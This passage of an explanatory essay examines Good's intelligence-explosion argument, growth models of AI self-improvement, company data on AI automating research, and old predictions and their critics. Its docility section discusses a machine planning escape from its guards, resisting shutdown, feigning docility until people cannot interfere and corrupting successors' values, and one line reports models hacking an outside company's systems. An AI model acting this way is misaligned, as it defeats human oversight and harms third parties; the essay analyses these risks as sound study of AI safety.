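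A short calculation reproduces these figures. Let people contribute a fixed effort of 1 and the system an effort of I, which also starts at 1, and let R be 1/(cI). Then

dI/dt = cI(1 + I).

With human effort alone, this would be dI/dt = cI, and setting c to (ln 2)/18 per month makes I double every 18 months. The solution of the full equation is

I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18), with t in months.

The right-hand side starts at one half and reaches 1 at 18 months. The left-hand side can equal 1 only if I is infinite. As with von Foerster's population, the choice of equation guaranteed that I would become infinite at a finite time.

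Eighteen months would be a "moderate" takeoff in Bostrom's terms, one that takes months or years. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days. A slow one takes decades or centuries, according to the summary of his chapter in *Superintelligence 6*. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was the least likely and expected the leading project to gain a decisive advantage over all others.

The formula also needs a unit of intelligence, and there is no agreed one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the biggest problem with Bostrom's book is its neglect of what intelligence is. The choice of unit changes the shape of the curve. For example, the exponential growth of the constant-resistance system in the table would become a straight line if the system were measured by the logarithm of its points. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument fails on some scales, and required only a scale that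 matches ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well.

### Do the gains run out?

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. He cites von Foerster's date of 2026 as a warning against extending a steep curve. He thinks the claim that intelligence will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude is unusual enough to need very strong evidence.

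Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the remaining fish are harder to catch. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved medicines in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end of that period each doubling required 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad argues that machines may be better researchers than people, but that the easy discoveries will be gone for them as well.

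The chip figures are less damaging than they seem. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, growing roughly three-million-fold. If machine researchers ran on such chips, and their number grew by even a hundredth of that multiple, there would have been 30,000 times as many of them to handle an 18-fold increase in difficulty. Thorstad says that hardware's resistance to improvement increased. That is true for each doubling, but Bostrom's R is the effort per additional unit, and the effort per additional transistor fell to less than a hundred-thousandth of what it had been.

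Thorstad's better argument is that more transistors do not mean proportionately more intelligence. Few people would say that computers became millions of times as intelligent over the past fifty years. He cites research on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought at most linear gains. The choice of scale matters here too, because the Elo rating he uses for chess and Go is logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. This does not explain the weather and oil results, so they are stronger evidence for his view.

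He also objects that bottlenecks limit acceleration. If an improvement speeds up nine-tenths of a process and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. A research project that takes 100 days, 10 of them spent waiting for a factory to make a part, will still take 10 days with infinitely fast researchers. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, which Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel wrote some years earlier, examines a list of such bottlenecks and judges them unlikely to matter much. Yudkowsky gives a more useful reply, which is that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around whatever holds it back. It might redesign the project so that the factory's part isn't needed. That works for only some delays, but even a tenfold acceleration of all science would be close to what Good meant by an explosion in 1962.

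Hardware also has physical limits. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions. These limits make endless growth impossible, but they do not show how far a machine could get by improving its software before reaching them. Thorstad replies that researchers have worked on search methods and neural networks for a long time, so the software may already be near the best possible. Both his view and Chalmers's opposite view are guesses about how much room for improvement remains.

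### The time between generations

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines the missing quantity that Yudkowsky's reactor illustrates, which Ord calls the generation time. This is the time a system needs to produce its successor. If it never falls below some fixed length, only a limited number of generations fit into any period, and if each makes a finite improvement, ability is finite at every date. With a new generation every six months and a tenfold gain each time, ability would grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in ten years but remain finite. A singularity in the strict sense requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, as it does in Solomonoff's series.

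Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. His example is

dA/dt = A ln A,

where A is an AI system's ability. If A starts at 10 and t is in years, it reaches about 520 after one year and 25 million after two. Even so, it has a finite value on every date. The usual economic models do not include this possibility. They make the growth of A proportional to a power of A, and then every case faster than exponential becomes infinite. Ord thinks these models make a singularity look easier to achieve than it is.

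His result weakens the most dramatic version of the prediction but does little to make the others safer. A government facing an increase by a factor of 10²⁰ in ten years would not be reassured that the curve never becomes vertical. It would care about the generation time, because that is how long people have to inspect one system before the next arrives. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, accordingly distinguish three feedback loops and consider the time lag in each. For example, a machine might rewrite a program in hours, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

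### Why docility stopped being a proviso

Good made one condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge included this condition when he quoted Good's paragraph. Chalmers and Yudkowsky quoted the same paragraph but stopped just before the condition, although both discussed the machine's values elsewhere.

Vinge thought Good had avoided discussing the worst consequences of his idea. He wrote that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also rejected locking it up and using only its answers. A machine that thinks a million times as fast as its guards would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape for every week that passes outside. He argued that strict built-in rules would not help either, because they would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build one without them.

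Bostrom later added two claims about such a machine's goals. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might aim to cure diseases or to make as many bottles as possible, and its intelligence alone would not make it give up making bottles. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that most goals give a machine reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and keep its current goals, an idea the stories of HAL and P-1 anticipated.

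These claims answer Samuel's objection that machines have no will of their own, because resistance to being switched off would be one of the "subsidiary intentions" he allowed for. Muehlhauser and Salamon make the related point that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences.

Good treated docility as something the first machine might simply have. If both theses are right, docility is hard to achieve, and a machine that lacks it has a reason to appear docile until people can no longer interfere. Good's plan to ask the machine for advice on control is then most dangerous when people most need sound advice.

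The theses are weaker than they first sound, however. Orthogonality means only that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, not that engineers are likely to build one. Thorstad mentions a doubt about even this, since better general reasoning might include better moral reasoning, though that would help only if the machine also cared about morality. Convergence depends on the machine's goal and abilities. A program that must add a column of figures by noon gains little from seizing power, and a weak machine that tries to seize it will probably fail.

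Chalmers considered building machines that answer questions but have no goals of their own, much like the "modern oracle" of Good's 1951 review. He thought this might be a useful first step but would not last, because someone would eventually build an independent machine. He therefore preferred to give the early machines good values, hoping they would pass these on. Every generation would have to do so successfully. If each has a 99 percent chance of preserving the values of the last, the values have about a 61 percent chance of surviving all 49 generations. Ord warns that a single AI with the wrong aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

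Speed also makes errors harder to correct. Ord argues that larger jumps between systems take away the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some challenges will arrive before people have a superintelligence they can trust to help with them. This is a problem for Good's 1982 suggestion that people might build the machine first and ask it about ethics afterwards.

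Thorstad's doubts about growth also bear on the danger. If machine intelligence rises slowly, rivals have time to catch up, governments have time to react, and no single system is likely to gain control of everything. Some recent arguments for catastrophe don't require an explosion and are based on more ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and influence over people. Thorstad replies that their defenders must show how these powers could destroy humanity, not just cause great damage. But even if growth is slow, people who gradually hand over more and more decisions, as Cade expected governments to do, could lose control.

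The table sets each part of Good's argument beside its later form and the main objection to it.

| Good in 1965 | Later form | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build an ultraintelligent machine. | Chalmers: there will be AI, and an extendible method will soon turn it into AI+. | The method that reaches the human level may not work beyond it. |
| Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it excels. | Chalmers: some skill, such as programming, improves itself and raises other skills with it. | Hanson: ability consists of many separate skills, with no single place to improve them. |
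| It could design even better machines. | Proportionality in Chalmers, returns well above 1 in Yudkowsky, falling resistance in Bostrom. | Thorstad: ideas become harder to find, and bottlenecks and physical limits remain. |
| An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. | It follows if no defeater intervenes, at a speed that depends on the generation time. | People or machines may decide not to build the next system, or may be unable to build it quickly. |
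| The machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it. | Almost any goal is possible, and most goals favour keeping power, so designers must get the values right. | Thorstad: without very fast growth, a machine may never have the power to cause a catastrophe. |

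## Is AI research now speeding itself up?

Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no machine on which to measure how much each improvement helps produce the next. AI companies now use their own systems to write code and run experiments, so researchers can try to measure this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. This conclusion depends on a few uncertain numbers and on a type of model that goes back to the 1980s.

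### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff's account of computers that improve themselves to infinity came with equations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) supposed that people had built a machine about as good at computer science as a person, and that they could buy more of them. He worked with the price of computing, which he took to halve every four years. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

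dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In the first equation, money turns into machine researchers, and each dollar buys more of them as x rises. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of the original size would halve the price every four years. Together the equations give

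dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The squared term makes c infinite at a finite date for any positive R, as it did for von Foerster's population. If R is 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21, so cutting the budget by 99 percent would delay the result by only about 17 years.

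Solomonoff didn't believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations no longer hold, and he expected the community to grow by a factor of at least 100 instead. He compared the effect to relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, fission power, lasers and large computers all arriving in a single year.

The second equation's assumption that discoveries never get harder to make is a more serious fault than the infinity. In the equation, doubling the size of the community always makes prices fall twice as fast, however far they have already fallen. Solomonoff was even more optimistic in an afterthought, where he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas in more detail than two scientists can in conversation.

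He also had no working example. Newell and Simon had tried and failed to get a later program, the General Problem Solver, to improve its own methods. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had written a program, Eurisko, that did well in several fields, but he could not get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

### Returns to research

The model researchers commonly use today includes the missing difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces it with a small example. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six papers, they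 need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes four, twice as many as before, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same.

In general, let S be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a program gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. Then

dS/dt = kE^λ S^(1−β).

The research exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps, and the difficulty exponent β determines how quickly further gains become harder. While people do the research, research effort E depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to the software level S. The percentage growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λ−β). As software improves, this rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

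The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose efficiency initially triples each year and β is 1, so r equals λ. The table gives efficiency as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years after full automation | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
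| 3 | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |
| 4.55 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

A modest difference in r separates a 32-fold improvement from an infinite one. But after the first year, the three cases are still so close that someone measuring software efficiency with a 20 percent error could confuse them. As with world population, the trend is visible earlier in the growth rate than in the total.

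The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between the exponents λ and β determines how quickly. If λ is 1 and β is five-sixths, for example, r is still 1.2, but the model takes about five and a half years to reach infinity.

No real system can follow the last column to the end. If a program needed a trillion operations to solve a problem at the start, its successor after four and a half years in the last column would need about 180, and at infinity it would need none. Researchers would run out of wasted operations to remove long before that. Forethought therefore expects r to fall as software approaches the limits of the hardware, and to be zero at those limits. The generation time Ord describes is another limit.

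Progress could still be fast if r is below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year before the pace drops much further.

### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Forethought collected central estimates for several fields from Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends.

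| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The range for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five, is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in a field, which ignores changes in their skill or equipment.

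Forethought then raised its best guess to between 1 and 4, because the estimates leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after a system's main training. It next lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power had grown throughout the period, whereas the model holds it fixed. Both adjustments are matters of judgement, and either could move r from one side of 1 to the other.

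In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, later work from the same organisation, Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the loop and expected a significant extra acceleration, less extreme than either enthusiasts or sceptics predict. They warned that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence their results. Their work does not independently confirm Eth and Davidson's analysis, because they acknowledge that both relied heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Errors in those estimates would skew both analyses in the same direction.

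### Does the loop need more computers?

The lower adjustment is now the main point of dispute. AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other work rather than the final training of its models.

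Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give one version of their model in which research effort is computing power raised to the power of two-thirds, multiplied by labour raised to the power of one-third. If AI provides eight times as much labour and computing power stays the same, effort only doubles. A thousand times as much labour produces ten times the effort. Automation therefore yields only about a third of the returns from increasing labour and computing power together, which puts the effective r below 1.

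Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a model that once filled a data centre can run on a laptop, researchers can run far more tests on the hardware they already have. Plentiful AI labour could also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. This reply is strong if small experiments lead to the same findings as large ones. There is some evidence that they can, since OpenAI predicted certain properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

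But some improvements appear only at large scale. In a 2025 paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms made the main stage of training 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Over five years, that is a factor of about 8 for the small models and nearly 100 for the largest. A laboratory that could not buy more computers might then run out of useful improvements, however many AI researchers it had. Cunningham and colleagues, who discuss the paper, mention a less discouraging explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that suit larger computers because they knew that larger computers were coming, and might have found others if they had expected computers to stay the same size.

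It is hard to tell from the historical record whether AI research is speeding itself up, because labour, computing power and software all grew at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments in which companies give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Such trials would be expensive, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

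Training time is a separate limit, since the main training of a leading model can take months. Forethought thinks this would delay an acceleration without preventing it. If software makes training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and a factor of 10 to train a larger model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes in its equations a delay between a gain in ability and the faster research that results. Like the delayed neutrons in Yudkowsky's reactor, this delay affects the speed of the process. Part of each gain may also be lost during development.

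### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and it requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1.

1. The return to research is r, with effort now including people, AI researchers and experiments. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research, so they put this at about 1.
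2. The second is the increase in research effort that comes from a more capable AI. Almost nobody has measured this.
3. The third is the increase in capability that comes from more efficient software. They put it at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems.

Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by at least 15 percent.

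The sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8 indicate how close the industry is to an average gain of 15 percent per point. At the start, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated that it multiplied their output by four. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so the average gain was about 9 percent per point. An average of 15 percent would have multiplied output by more than nine over the sixteen points.

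The comparison of 9 with 15 makes the result look more certain than it is. The staff estimate of a factor of four is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A factor of 2 over the same sixteen points would mean only 4 percent per point. Research effort also includes computing power, so when staff work faster, total effort rises by less than their own output.

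Other uncertainties could lower the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use in their calculation, a 2026 estimate that efficiency grows tenfold each year when all software improvements are counted. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which is below 9 percent.

An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose that the first twelve of the sixteen points doubled output and the last four doubled it again. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last four points would have raised output by 19 percent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their finding is good evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over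 the sixteen points as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the most recent models.

They also leave out a financial loop, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more computers, which make AI more capable. They expect this loop to be slower, but it could produce an acceleration even if software alone could not. So far, outside investors have funded much of the spending, so the growth in computers also reflects what investors expect AI to do later.

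### What the companies report

Most of the evidence about AI inside the leading laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains the most detailed figures. The company reports that by May its AI system Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

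The fourfold estimate comes from a poll in which 130 research staff compared their output with what they thought they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Caution about such gains is reasonable because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, an influential 2025 study found that AI had made experienced programmers less productive, although the study tested much weaker systems.

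Anthropic runs a test that resembles a small version of what Good had in mind, in which one AI system improves the training of another. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But people chose the goal and the measure of success, and the model could time each attempt to see whether it had worked, whereas much of AI research has no such quick and certain test.

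Anthropic also tested models' judgement, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the earlier part of each session and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these results do not show that the model has better judgement than a researcher. They are more useful for tracking improvement between models, provided that the judge does not score answers higher for having a style like its own.

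In a longer project, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed and ran every experiment. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours, but most laboratories could easily afford the computing. People again chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

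In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. The scale, which Epoch devised, runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, but it is not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company used its own models to make the ratings.

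AI can lead a rising share of the work without making research much faster. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work can also become a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude produces it, which is the kind of limit Thorstad had described.

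To show the pace of progress, Anthropic cites the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It says this length now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. The three models it gives as examples do not show this acceleration, though three are too few to establish a trend in either direction. The length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half the following year, a factor of more than 20, and then to twelve hours over the next year, a factor of 8.

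Even a clear acceleration would not show that AI was causing it, because progress could also speed up if companies were simply spending more. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and that the world's stock of AI chips grew more than threefold a year.

OpenAI's figures raise the same problem. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for its own programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. It would be unlikely to pay for this if the AI were useless. But the increase also means that OpenAI is putting more into research, so if its progress did not speed up, it would be getting less progress for each unit of input. In a post that September, mentioned in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI described its progress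 towards automated research and said it had paused some training after its models hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a startup. Safety problems can therefore interrupt the loop even where the technology works.

Outside research suggests that these abilities are uneven. In a 2025 comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to those of human researchers. But Trehan and Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research in 2026 and found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in carrying it out. The companies similarly report that their models beat people at optimisation problems but often fail at complex debugging.

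This unevenness could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt. They also think AI might improve faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier and more economically important abilities improve at the old pace.

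### Where Good's argument stands

Good expected people to build an ultraintelligent machine, educate it, and only then ask it to design another. Instead, systems that are still worse than people at many kinds of intellectual work already write most of the code at one of the companies that build them. This supports his view that machines can design machines. It also means that the transition is longer than a single handover from human designers to a machine. In 1959, Good had hoped for a longer transition because it would give people time to adapt.

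His inference that a better designer would build a better machine has partial support. Claude can greatly speed up the training of another model when a person sets the goal, but Anthropic does not claim that Claude has designed its own successor. The present data also come from systems that are at or below the level of good human researchers in most respects, so we cannot tell from them whether a machine far above that level would find improvements more easily or have few left to find.

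The evidence is most relevant to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues quote his sentence and reply that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck breaks the loop. Their models justify this reply even if their estimate of 9 percent is wrong. But they define an intelligence explosion as capability that becomes infinite in a finite time, a stricter definition than Good's. In Forethought's example with r at 0.7, the loop never sustains itself, yet software doubles five times in about ten months, whereas five doublings took 75 years for Price's journals.

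None of these measurements tests Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. The September index records how much work Claude leads, and a machine could lead all of it without being docile.

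## How have the early predictions and their critics held up?

In 1962, Good guessed when the ultraintelligent machine would arrive, and it is now almost half a century late. Other researchers of the time also named dates. Critics replied that computers would never reach that level, or would not reach it by the methods then in use. Enough time has passed to check the claims of both sides.

### Dates that came and went

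Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the best-known predictions to their original sources, and most of the dates below come from his work. Herbert Simon co-wrote the Logic Theorist, and Marvin Minsky was a leading AI researcher at MIT.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer becomes world chess champion, and one proves an important new theorem | 1967 |
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
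| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a person can do | 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | An ultraintelligent machine and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| Minsky, reported in 1964 | Computers are smarter than people in many ways | about 1994 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| *Life* magazine, 1970, quoting Minsky | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |
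| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

Every predicted date has passed without the machine being built, although Minsky's phrase "in many ways" makes his prediction too vague to score. Good also pushed his forecasts back. In 1959 he put an artificial brain 20 years away, and he put an ultraintelligent machine 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970.

Simon's 1957 predictions came true, but in about forty years instead of ten. In 1996, a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match.

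People often date Simon's twenty-year prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser gives 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level intelligence, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or give four haircuts in an hour, while a person can write one report or give two haircuts. The machine is better at both, but it gives up two and a half reports for each haircut, while the person gives up only half a report. More work therefore gets done if the person cuts hair and the machine writes reports. Simon's forecast about jobs is thus compatible with his literal claim that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", and that claim was wrong.

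The most extravagant forecast may not be genuine. In *Life*, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics within three to eight years. It would then teach itself, and within months its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach was certainly careless, since he called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot he had apparently never seen working. Minsky later said he had agreed with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, that an intelligent machine would take four to 400 years. The earliest version of this estimate that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977, when McCarthy said five to 500 years, a forecast that nobody can prove too optimistic before 2477.

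Minsky did, however, predict in 1966 that once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", a rapid evolutionary process would begin. He gave no date, so the passage of time alone cannot prove the prediction wrong.

Researchers who did not publish forecasts were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. Such computers had not arrived by 1992 or 2022, when the first two periods ended, so only the last group could still be right.

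### The view from 1964

The business magazine *Fortune* published a fairly balanced account of the field, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). Burck described three fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would make people inferior, and that people would let them make moral and social decisions. He dismissed the first and thought businesses had good reason to avoid the last, since a company that left its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter competitors.

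He let the researchers disagree on the question of inferiority. Simon stood by his chess prediction, which had three years left. Minsky thought a computer might hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if people worked hard, or never if they loafed. Samuel expected that in twenty years or so, businessmen would be able to discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees. This became possible nearly forty years after the date he predicted.

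Samuel also accepted that one machine might design and build a more powerful one, which is the central step in Good's argument. But he insisted that people would first have to show it how, which would require them to understand even more than the machine did. Present systems are evidence against this, because they learn to write programs from examples, and the people who train them could not list the rules those systems use.

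Burck reported an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents per cell and 1 cent per connection. The arithmetic is badly wrong. He said the brain has 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which comes to $500 million for the cells and $10 billion for the connections. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the total would be only about $1 trillion, a millionth of the printed figure.

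Burck's account of computer poetry shows how people then expected machines to write. Engineers in California had sorted several thousand words into groups and had a computer fill sentence patterns with them at random. One poem began, "To belch yet not to boast, that is the hug". Burck reasoned that to make a computer write like Shakespeare, a programmer would have to decide exactly what made Shakespeare good, then write instructions several times as long as his works. He was probably right about the difficulty, but later programmers avoided the task by building systems that learn from existing writing.

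The subject was respectable enough inside the American government for Howard Campaigne of the National Security Agency to write a paper on it, probably in about 1964, judging by its bibliography. In extracts reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books, Campaigne argues that if people can build a thinking machine then they must, as "a matter of self-respect", and compares building one to climbing Everest and putting a man on the moon. His motive differs from Good's concern for survival and Cade's fear of rivals. The bibliography lists a 1963 paper by Good on the economical construction of an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine", so the idea had reached the agency before Good published his monograph.

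Campaigne considered predictions of a machine chess champion "fatuous". He pointed out that a cyclist would win every Olympic footrace if the rules allowed bicycles. He proposed that a better sign of progress would be when the rules of chess had to prohibit mechanical aids. The rules now prohibit them, because a player with a phone could beat any grandmaster.

### What the critics got right

In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube published one of the first book-length attacks on machine intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, who stopped reading after four chapters, Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But nobody has shown that human thought escapes this limit, so it doesn't separate people from machines. Taube also argued that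 translation requires intuition and that computers cannot have it. He seems to have argued that machines cannot learn, although he knew about programs that learned checkers. Computers now translate and learn, whether or not they use intuition.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had better arguments. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that every branch of the field had an early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. The many problems researchers had solved quickly were the easy ones. Simon and his colleagues had announced a chess program that was good in the opening, but in its last official game, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years without getting a system that worked well.

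Dreyfus also pointed out that the machine proof about isosceles triangles that Good had admired in 1962 was not new. He traced it to Pappus, who worked around AD 300, whereas Ashby had praised it as something the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years.

Dreyfus then argued that the difficulties had a common cause. People notice things at the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the incidental, and use context to interpret ambiguous sentences. He thought that nobody could program a digital computer to do these things, and that major progress in the areas that need them "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only prototype he knew.

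Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. He called Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess a muddle. Papert was right about chess. Digital computers can now also translate, and they usually choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word, so Dreyfus was wrong about what they could do.

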